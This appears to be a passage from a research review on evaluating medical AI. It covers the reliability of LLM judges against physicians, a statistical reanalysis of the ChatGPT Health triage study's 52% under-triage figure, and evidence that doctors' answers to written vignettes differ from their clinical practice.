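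LLM judges are also fast. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 took less than two seconds to judge each answer. A judge's scores are mostly consistent across repeated runs, with an average kappa of 0.90 in the Rwandan study, but there are drastic exceptions. Physicians gave one answer about a disease's hereditary risk 5 out of 5. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score the same answer 50 times, it gave a 5 in 52% of the runs and a 1 in 34%.

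The method has spread quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026 that used LLM judges in health care.

### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt normally contains the question or case, the answer and a rubric. Researchers may add a reference answer or examples of graded answers. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on difficult hospital cases, the judge scores one quality at a time from 0 to 3, using a written description of each score. Its prompt includes the case and the opinion being scored, but no competing opinions. The prompt includes the published diagnosis only when the judge is scoring the final conclusion.

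A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier. Without one, a judge that lacks the information that jaw pain on exertion can come from the heart may approve of the dental appointment, as the three dentists did. If the prompt includes the reference answer "emergency department, now", the judge only has to compare the two answers. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the physicians put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For a small DeepSeek model, the correlation was 0.51 with reference answers and 0.18 without. Larger models generally depended less on reference answers.

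Researchers who use several models as judges combine the scores by averaging or voting. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) takes the median score from a jury of five models, so that one unusually severe model can't decide the result. The models score very differently. For example, Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm averaged about twice the jury's mean.

Finally, researchers check the judge's scores against human judgment. Bokov and colleagues had six physicians rate opinions on 110 cases. They used 80 of the cases to revise the judge's instructions until its scores came closer to the physicians', and the other 30 to check the result. Other checks are much more limited. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians reviewed the judge's scores on nine answers. The human evaluators in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized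 Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) weren't clinicians.

### The South African jury

The most detailed argument for using a jury of language models to grade medical answers comes from a study at a public hospital in Johannesburg. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 score 3,334 diagnoses on 300 real cases. Language models had made most of the diagnoses, and the hospital's ward doctors had made 300.

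Two specialists studied the records for each case and agreed on a diagnosis. The judges received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the reference answer, but not the case itself. They scored each diagnosis being tested from 1 to 5 on up to four qualities, including safety, and the researchers averaged the three judges' scores.

The panels scored only 330 of the 3,334 diagnoses, so the comparison with doctors is limited to those. A second set of panels rescored 30 of those 330 with the same limited information the jury had.

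| Compared with the first panels | Jury | Second panels |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses compared | about 330 | 30 |
| Average score for diagnosis | 0.89 lower | 0.40 lower |
| Average score for safety | 0.93 lower | 0.10 lower |
| Rank correlation for diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation for safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Severe-risk errors | 4.2% | 16.7% |

The jury was stricter than the first panels, but its ranking of the diagnoses was closer to theirs than the second panels' ranking was. It also ranked eight of the sources of diagnoses in nearly the same order as the first panels did.

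A severe-risk error is one where the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury's 4.2% works out to 4 of about 95 dangerous diagnoses. The second panels' 16.7% comes from one or two errors, most likely 2 of 12. With so few cases, their true rate could be from about 2% to 48%. Rouillard and colleagues estimate a probability of about 96% that the jury's rate is lower.

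Strictness probably helped the jury avoid severe-risk errors, because the measure doesn't count false alarms. A judge that rated every diagnosis as dangerous would never make such an error. The measure also depends on the first panel having been right. In one case, the panel had marked a diagnosis as unsafe for omitting tuberculosis, although tuberculosis was on the list. In another, the panel's concern depended on the patient's age, which the judges didn't have.

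### Calibrating a strict judge

If a judge is consistently about a point too strict, researchers can correct its scores. Rouillard and colleagues used isotonic regression, which works like a conversion table from the judge's scores to the panel's. As the judge's score rises, the converted score can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall.

Suppose the diagnoses that a judge scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average panel scores of 2.0, 3.1, 3.9 and 3.7. The method converts the judge's 1 to 2.0 and its 2 to 3.1. The panel average falls between the judge's 3 and 4 when it should rise, so the method merges the two averages and converts both scores to 3.8 if equally many diagnoses received each. The researchers made a separate conversion for each judge and each quality, and tested it on diagnoses they hadn't used to build it.

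After calibration, the jury's average scores matched the panels', and its typical error on the diagnosis score fell from 1.4 points to 1.0. The rank correlation stayed about the same, at 0.67, as expected, because calibration never reverses the order of two diagnoses from the same judge. If a judge scores a dangerous diagnosis above a safe one, calibration can at best make their scores equal.

### Why more judges may not help

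Voting corrects errors that only a minority of the judges make. In the South African study, the three judges made severe-risk errors on roughly 5, 7 and 3 of the 95 dangerous diagnoses. If those errors had been independent, two or more judges would have erred together on fewer than one diagnosis on average, but they did so on five. The jury made four severe-risk errors, one more than o3 made alone.

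Similar training may explain some of these shared errors, but others may be the panel's. If the panel overlooked a diagnosis on the list, three judges that graded correctly would all disagree with the panel.

The German study by Philipp and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from combining judges. They had nine language models mark the answers in their benchmark, MedQADE, and compared the marks with the majority view of ten doctors. The best single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694. The best combination of up to seven judges, a vote of five models, had a kappa of 0.695. Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the combination using the same questions.

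Voting is more useful when judges err in opposite directions, for example when one is too lenient and another too strict.

### Agreement depends on the question

Williams and colleagues tested five language models as judges of answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. Each judge received a rubric with 11 qualities and four examples of human scores. The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a quality if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with equivalence on 4 of the 11 qualities. GPT-5 was generally too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The best jury, which combined judges' scores using weights fitted to the same doctors' scores, was equivalent on 5 qualities, while an equally weighted jury was equivalent on only one.

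None of the judges detected the demographic bias that the local doctors saw in the answers. Despite instructions to ignore length, Claude and Gemini favored longer answers much more than the doctors did. Most of the judges were less accurate in Kinyarwanda than in English. Claude's average gap from the doctors was only 0.05 points larger in Kinyarwanda, while MedGemma's was 0.24 points larger.

These results look much worse than the South African ones, but the tasks were different. The judges in the South African study could compare a diagnosis with the panel's own, while those in the Rwandan study had no such reference when deciding, for example, whether an answer suited a rural clinic.

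Specific criteria also make a grader's task easier. OpenAI reports that its grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709 against doctors' marks on HealthBench's criteria. An F1 score combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that are correct with the share of met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything "met". Random marking at the doctors' rate of 77% "met" would score about 0.5. Two doctors who disagreed as often as HealthBench's doctors do would score about 0.68, so the grader agrees with doctors about as well as another doctor does.

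MedHELM's jury of language models rated accuracy, completeness and clarity. Its agreement with clinicians (ICC 0.47) was slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (ICC 0.43), though neither figure is high. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) also cites the 0.47 figure.

A language model judge can agree well with human reviewers overall but poorly on the quality that matters most. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a judge's overall agreement with one of two human reviewers was about as good as the reviewers' agreement with each other, but its kappa with the reviewers on factual consistency was near zero. The researchers left factual consistency out of their further analysis.

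Language models used as judges also rarely abstain when they can't judge an answer. Unlike the doctors in the MedQADE study, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini marked all 19,000 answers without abstaining. Researchers therefore can't rely on abstentions to identify which marks a doctor should check.

Li and colleagues found that language model judges' rates of agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of the items but the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is an easy test because if three experts split between "safe" and "unsafe", either verdict matches at least one of them.

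### Self-preference

A language model acting as a judge may favor its own answers or those of a related model, perhaps because it favors their style or makes the same errors. Philipp and colleagues tested this by comparing the marks each judge gave its own answers with the marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models gave themselves higher marks, by 8 to 16 percentage points, which is easily enough to change which of two similar models scores better. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, gave itself lower marks.

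Rouillard and colleagues found no clear self-preference. Judges scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on average. The reference answer may have limited favoritism, and the judges were also much more capable than most in the German study.

Both tests compare judges with other judges, so they can't detect a preference that all the judges share. Pakull and colleagues found signs of such a preference when they had six models choose between discharge summaries written by people and by models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. For all six judges, when the order changed the choice, the change favored the model-written summary more often than the human-written one.

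Doctors may have the opposite preference. In the Rwandan study, doctors had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to answers written by other clinicians. The doctors may have been biased, or the clinicians' answers may have had strengths that the judges missed.

Researchers can at least avoid having a model grade its own answers. The main judge in the health checkup study came from a company whose models had not written any of the answers. But in *No-Harm-Jury*, Ministral 14B wrote all the answers and was also one of the graders.

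### When the judge's model writes the reference answers

Zhao and colleagues collected 25 patient questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases and had seven models answer them. Three specialists rated GPT-4's answers highest, at 4.77 out of 5 on average. Writing reference answers by hand takes time, so the researchers used GPT-4's answers as the reference and had judges score the other models' answers against them. Among the judges, GPT-4 agreed best with the specialists, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

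Using GPT-4 both to write the reference answers and to judge other models against them is partly circular. If GPT-4 had wrongly learned that one of the diseases is never inherited, its reference answer would contain that error, so a model that repeated it would match the reference and a model that answered correctly would lose points. GPT-4 would be unlikely to catch the error when judging, since it had learned the same thing. A newer model could therefore score lower for being more accurate than GPT-4.

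The specialists' ratings reduce the concern about circularity, because they suggest that GPT-4's answers contained few serious errors. The specialists also scored the other models' answers independently of the reference. GPT-4 still did fairly well as a judge without the reference answers, with a correlation of 0.69 in the paper's table and 0.66 in its text, so circularity probably doesn't explain most of the agreement. The method would be much more worrying if other researchers used it without first having specialists check the reference answers.

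### Does matching doctors justify replacing them?

The usual argument for replacing doctors with LLM judges as graders is that the judges agree with doctors as well as doctors agree with each other. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, found several studies in which judges did at least that well, but this agreement alone is not enough to justify replacing doctors.

Comparisons between model judges and doctors are often unfair, because a panel's average is more reliable than one doctor's score and therefore easier to agree with. If the correlation between individual doctors is 0.43, a judge exactly as good as one doctor will have a correlation of about 0.55 with the average of three, and so will wrongly appear better than a doctor. Philipp and colleagues avoided this by comparing each doctor with the majority of the other nine. The doctors' average kappa was 0.709,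 slightly above the best judge's 0.694. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa was 0.32 between two doctors and 0.22 between a doctor and a judge. The doctors had discussed their larger disagreements, which would have raised their figure.

Doctors also have to agree with each other enough for their scores to serve as a standard. When the South African panels scored the lists of possible diagnoses on admission, the rank correlation between the first and second panels was only 0.11. The jury's was 0.52, but the panels agreed too little for that comparison to be strong evidence for the jury.

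Even if a judge and a doctor agree equally well with a panel, they may make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong mark to 50 of 1,000 answers. The doctor's mistakes are scattered, while the judge's are all wrong drug doses it missed. This judge would give high marks to a model that often gets doses wrong, and grading more answers wouldn't correct the error. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) provides some evidence of such patterns, as its human graders penalized subtle factual errors and missing information that LLM judges tended to overlook. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument for replacing doctors with LLM judges, because such patterns can't be detected from a single agreement figure.

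The argument also assumes that the doctors are correct. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the South African cases, had the most senior specialists review 20 cases in which the panels and the models disagreed most. Their verdicts suggested that the models' combined diagnoses were better than the panels'. These were extreme cases, and the senior specialists were also giving opinions. But if the panels were sometimes wrong, a judge that graded an answer correctly could get a lower agreement score for differing from them.

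A language model that grades one set of answers well may grade another poorly. Li and colleagues describe a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 at first and 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

For narrow tasks, a judge can still do most of the grading. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge that sorted answers to questions about surgery into four defined categories, and it agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). A judge can also help select what doctors should review. In the South African study, the panels were more likely to reject a ward diagnosis when models' diagnoses for the same patient had scored low on safety when compared with it. Doctors who use a judge in this way should also check a random sample of the answers it passes, since any dangerous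 answers it misses will be among them.

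## Answer format and number of cases: the ChatGPT Health triage study

Researchers can avoid most grading work by making a chatbot choose its answer from a short list. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February, and the press widely reported its finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The 52% comes from answers about two invented patients, one with asthma and one with diabetes. Later experiments on other models suggest that the rate also depends on whether a chatbot has to pick a letter or can answer in its own words.

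### How the researchers ran the test

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, for 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians who co-wrote the paper independently assigned each vignette to one of four levels of urgency. They worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues call these judgments the "gold standard".

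Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient passed on a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. The team entered the resulting 960 prompts on ChatGPT Health's website from January 9 to 11, each in a new conversation. They instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

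The table shows the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

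ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It never recommended the emergency department for a patient who needed only home care, and every under-triaged emergency got a C, one level too low. The patient's race made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule one out. Under-triage could be from 8 percentage points less common to 14 percentage points more common among Black patients than among white patients.

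One of the journal's reviewers thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained their design in the published *Peer Review File*. Standard wording let them attribute a change in advice to the patient's race or a friend's remark rather than to writing style, and answers given as a single letter left little room for subjective interpretation. They also argued that clear, complete vignettes probably make the test easier, since real users leave out details. They did not test other prompts, and they listed the forced choice among the paper's limitations.

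Another reviewer objected that people with real emergencies are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. The researchers answered that some will ask anyway, because the tool is available day and night and accepts urgent questions. They added that OpenAI's own HealthBench covers emergency referrals.

### Friends' remarks and crisis banners

The 16 variants are most useful for showing what changes the advice, because each patient can be compared with an almost identical one. Friends' remarks had the clearest effect, which psychologists call anchoring: early information pulls a later judgment toward it. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one.

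The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Changes were four times as common (13.3% against 3.3%), not nearly twelve times, as the odds ratio might suggest. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 4.5, and the higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares variants of the same vignette. Of the 32 changed answers, 30 were still acceptable to the physicians. Remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in the vignettes with one correct level. The study therefore shows that a friend's opinion can change the answer in a borderline case, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss a clear emergency.

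The team also recorded whether a banner for the 988 crisis line appeared in responses to seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when the message also reported normal test results. This is a serious fault because normal blood tests are no evidence that someone is safe.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also describes the banner as more reliable for patients who hadn't thought of a method than for those who had. According to its supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients with a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) to the others, and 23 of those 25 came from a single scenario. The banner was clearly inconsistent, but these counts are weak evidence that it was less reliable for the patients at greatest risk.

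### Two scenarios behind the headline

The same supplement breaks down the emergencies by scenario. The table shows how many responses were under-triaged.

| Scenario | Symptoms only | With test results and other findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| **These two** | **15 of 32** | **18 of 32** | **33 of 64 (52%)** |
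| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |
| **All six** | **15 of 96** | **18 of 96** | **33 of 192 (17%)** |

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the fuller version of the case, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often identified such signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Another patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health directed this patient to the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, yet Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it "didn't tell" patients with the condition to go to the hospital.

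Ramaswamy and colleagues added the four classic emergencies after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergency vignettes. They concluded that ChatGPT Health recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for the second claim comes from one asthma patient. The team ran the extra scenarios on January 27, more than two weeks after the main test, and acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

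The pooled figure of 17% isn't the true rate either, because the six scenarios weren't a random sample of the emergencies that people describe to chatbots. The researchers chose the four extra ones because they were textbook cases. One more scenario with results like the asthma patient's would raise the rate to 27%.

The rate also depends on what the panel counted as an emergency. In 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the physicians accepted either C or D, and ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of its responses. If the panel had required D for all of these, the chatbot would have under-triaged about 70% of emergencies. If the panel had instead accepted C for the asthma patient, that would have left 5 under-triaged responses out of 32, or 16%.

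### How much information 64 responses contain

As with the altered versions of NOHARM's cases, responses to variants of the same scenario tend to be right or wrong together, which statisticians call clustering. The design effect measures how much clustering reduces the value of a sample:

**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ**

Here *m* is the number of responses per scenario and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same scenario. If ρ is 0, responses to the same scenario are no more alike than responses to different scenarios, and if it is 1, they are all the same. The effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by the design effect. It tells us how many independent responses would carry as much information.

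Each of the two emergency scenarios had 32 responses. If responses to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5, so the 64 responses give about as much information as four independent ones. The equivalent number of independent responses is about 16 if the correlation is 0.1 and two if it is 1. The correlation estimated from the published counts is roughly 0.7, though two scenarios are far too few for a good estimate.

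If the 64 responses were independent, the margin of error on the 52% would be about 12 percentage points. With an effective sample size of four, it is about 50 points, so the data are consistent with almost any rate of under-triage for emergencies in general.

More variants would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a million variants of two scenarios carry no more information than four independent responses. Testing 64 different emergencies once each would have taken the same number of prompts and given an effective sample size of 64.

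A reviewer made much the same point, writing that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed. Their tests for the effects of race, sex, remarks and obstacles account for clustering. But the abstract gives the 52% without a confidence interval and doesn't mention that it comes from only two scenarios.

Confidence intervals can also mislead when they ignore the clustering of answers by case. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models given a standard prompt correctly identified 100% of emergencies (95% confidence interval 98.2% to 100%), but the set had only two emergency cases. An interval that narrow is consistent with about 200 answers, and it describes how reliably those models handle those two cases. If the two cases were a random sample of emergencies, a model that got both right could still have a true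 miss rate as high as 78%.

### Letters and free text

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two replications on other models to find out how much of the under-triage came from the exam-like prompt.

For the first, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% with the exam-like prompt and 70.1% when they received an ordinary patient's message and could answer freely. The researchers then changed only the answer format in one asthma scenario and ran each version 25 times. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

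| Model | Had to choose a letter | Could answer freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models that always recommended emergency care in their own words usually or always chose a less urgent option when answering with a letter. This is strong evidence that the answer format can determine the result for a particular case, but all 25 runs used the same scenario. On the symptoms-only version of the original asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter for all 16 variants, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it for 7.

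Claude Opus's results also gave some support to the original study's concern about friends' remarks. For the ketoacidosis patient described by symptoms alone, the model chose emergency care in all eight variants without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found no such effect in clear emergencies with ChatGPT Health.

In the second replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 vignettes to six models. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. They tested each of the two wordings with both answer formats, which gave four versions of the test.

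| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, with free-text answers to patients' messages scoring about three points lower than letters chosen with the original prompt. The first replication found the opposite. The three-point drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.020), but the test treated 360 combinations of model and vignette as independent when they came from only 30 scenarios, which weakens the evidence. The 84.4% casts some doubt on the idea that tidy vignettes make the test easier, at least when the patient's message contains the same facts.

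Under-triage of emergencies changed much more. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 48 responses, all for the asthma patient described by symptoms alone. With a patient's message and free-text answers, the rate tripled to 50%, close to the original study's headline rate, and all the under-triaged answers counted as a C.

Many of the answers sound more urgent than a C ("within 24–48 hours"). For the ketoacidosis patient described by symptoms alone, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters, under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any "if". The scale has no letter for "today", which falls between "now" and "within 24–48 hours",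 and the judges could differ widely on such answers. When the models gave free-text answers to the original wording of this case, one judge counted 1 of 6 as emergency advice and the other counted 5 of 6.

About 60% of all the free-text answers to patients' messages gave advice that depended on something the patient would have to check or report, and 37% asked a question. Patients could reply in normal use, but not in either form of the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a conversation with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment.

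In another experiment, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same 60 vignettes, to find where the answer format has its effect (*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*). The researchers could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly from a model's activity while it read the case, whichever answer format it had to use. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format affects the choice of answer more than the reading of the case, though the researchers can't rule out differences they didn't measure. Having to choose a letter lowered accuracy by 17 points for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and raised it by 10 for the larger Gemma 3 12B.

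### What the replications leave open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. The original team logged the model behind it as "gpt-5-mini thinking", which was not among the six models in the second replication. Those six may be better at triage, in which case their 17% doesn't show that the 52% was wrong for ChatGPT Health.

The second replication also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man with no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had made only one of its 33 errors on the four emergency prompts with this variant, and the other 32 on variants that the replication left out. Results on one variant can differ greatly from results on the others. For example, ChatGPT Health got this variant of the symptoms-only asthma case right and the other 15 wrong.

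The experiment also cannot fully separate bad advice from bad scoring. The researchers collected new answers for each format instead of scoring the same advice in two ways, so a model may really have given less urgent advice in free text. They acknowledge this and have narrowed their claim since an earlier version of the paper, when they wrote in the title that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure.

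The reference answers are also in some doubt. A physician on the replication team reviewed a sample of free-text answers that was deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. For 15 disputed answers, the triage level this physician thought right fell within the original panel's accepted range only 6 times. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The three original physicians agreed almost perfectly with each other, but they all used the same set of guidelines. The original panel may still have been right, since the other view comes from a single physician and a small, unrepresentative sample.

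Forced choice doesn't always produce high under-triage. The chatbots in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues also had to pick one of four levels, and they missed few emergencies. That test had 28 emergency cases, so one difficult case affected the result much less.

### Replies and later tests

OpenAI's spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Gizmodo that follow-up questions from the user or the chatbot can change the assessment of risk. This is a fair criticism of the prompt, which forbade such questions, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have asked the asthma patient the right ones.

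Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the replications. They had already conceded in their paper that open-ended answers might contain more hedged advice. According to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, a press release from their institution, Mount Sinai, they plan to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

The product has changed since January. OpenAI reported in June that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). In July, the company opened the health feature to users across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). No one appears to have published results for the original vignettes on the new version, so it isn't known whether ChatGPT still tells the asthma patient to wait.

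Related tests show that newer models still under-triage some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of its 50 high-risk responses to respiratory questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 of 50. These tests used different questions and general chatbots, so they can't show what ChatGPT Health would do.

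*ELICITED* (2026) is a triage test in which the model can gather information through conversation. It also measures how many levels too low each answer is on a five-level scale, and the models' ranking changes depending on whether small errors count. The original study would look less alarming by that kind of measure because all 33 under-triaged emergencies were off by one level, though one level can matter a great deal if the patient is struggling to breathe.

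### What a report should state

Ramaswamy and colleagues published their exact prompts, the dates, the model's name, and every vignette and response. This made the disagreement over the 52% much easier to investigate, because other researchers could rerun the cases and trace the errors to the asthma patient.

Two reporting guidelines call for much of this information. TRIPOD-LLM covers medical studies of language models in general, and the paper follows it in reporting its prompts. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), published in 2025, is specifically for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Under CHART, researchers should identify the model and its version, explain how they developed their prompts, say when and how they queried the chatbot, define good performance, and explain how they chose the sample size.

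A triage study should report the number of independent scenarios at each level of urgency as well as the number of responses. It should also state the answer format alongside the result, with any rule used to convert free text into urgency levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues go further and recommend testing both letter and free-text answers, which roughly doubles the number of prompts but shows how much the result depends on the format.

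The headline finding could then read: "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health (gpt-5-mini thinking) under-triaged 28 of 32 versions of one asthma case and 5 of 32 versions of one ketoacidosis case when it had to choose one of four triage levels without asking questions."

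## Panel verdicts compared with laboratory tests, confirmed diagnoses and patient outcomes

Vignettes show what a doctor or a model advises on a written case. Long before language models, researchers studied whether doctors' answers to vignettes predict what they do with patients, and the results varied widely between countries.

### Whether vignettes predict practice

The 2000 trial at US veterans' medical centers measured doctors' work in three ways. Actors trained to portray an illness, called standardized patients, visited the doctors' clinics unannounced and reported what happened. The researchers also scored the medical records of those visits and the doctors' answers to vignettes of the same cases. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* reports that the doctors met 76.2% of the quality criteria with the actors, 71.0% on the vignettes and 65.6% in the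 records. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) reports 73%, 68% and 63% for the same three measures in a later study of 116 doctors at four American sites.

The vignettes slightly underestimated practice, by no more than about five points. The records underestimated it more, presumably because doctors don't write down everything they do. Records can also be unreliable evidence of what a patient has. In another study by the leader of the 2004 research, the recorded diagnosis was wrong 43% of the time, and secondary diagnoses were noted correctly in only 27% of cases.

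These are group averages, so individual doctors may have done much better or worse on the vignettes than in the clinic. The 2000 trial is good evidence that vignettes predict how well American doctors follow experts' criteria, but the actors weren't ill, so the trial couldn't test whether following those criteria makes patients healthier.

Studies in China and India found a much larger gap in the opposite direction. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) sent actors with a persistent cough and fever to clinics and hospitals in three provinces. Doctors who asked the right questions heard about night sweats and weight loss, which are classic signs of tuberculosis. The researchers accepted a referral, a chest X-ray or a sputum test as correct, even if the doctor also prescribed something useless. Only 41% of the 274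 visits met this standard. When the researchers later tested doctors on the same case as a vignette, the doctors managed it correctly 45 percentage points more often than in the visits and prescribed antibiotics 24 points less often.

Researchers call this difference between what clinicians know and what they do the know-do gap. It was even larger in Delhi, where doctors recommended an X-ray or sputum test 62 percentage points more often on paper than with actors, according to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*. *Do No Harm* reports that in the Indian state of Bihar, 20.9% of practitioners prescribed a potentially harmful treatment for a child's diarrhea in a vignette, but 71.9% did so in practice. Pressure from patients, lack of time and income from selling drugs are more likely reasons for the gap than lack of formal training, which is common in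 the region but can't explain why the same people did better on paper.

A language model doesn't earn money from prescriptions or get tired, but a person still has to act on its answer, and members of the public who used chatbots on written scenarios often failed to do so. The know-do gap, the difference between what clinicians know and what they do, also complicates vignette comparisons between models and doctors. Where the gap is large, a doctor's vignette score overstates the care that patients get now, and a model's score overstates the care they would get from a busy clinician who reads its advice.

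### What each harder standard establishes

Researchers can check a panel's verdict against several kinds of evidence. The table ranks these by how directly each relates to a patient's health.

| Standard | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes such as death or hospital admission | Whether patients did better | Rare, and with many other causes |
| Follow-up by phone or at later visits | How the illness developed | Some patients can't be reached, and many minor illnesses get better anyway |
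| Pathology and discharge diagnoses | What illness the patient had | Available only for patients whom doctors investigated |
| Laboratory tests | Whether the patient had a particular condition that day | Few conditions have a decisive test |
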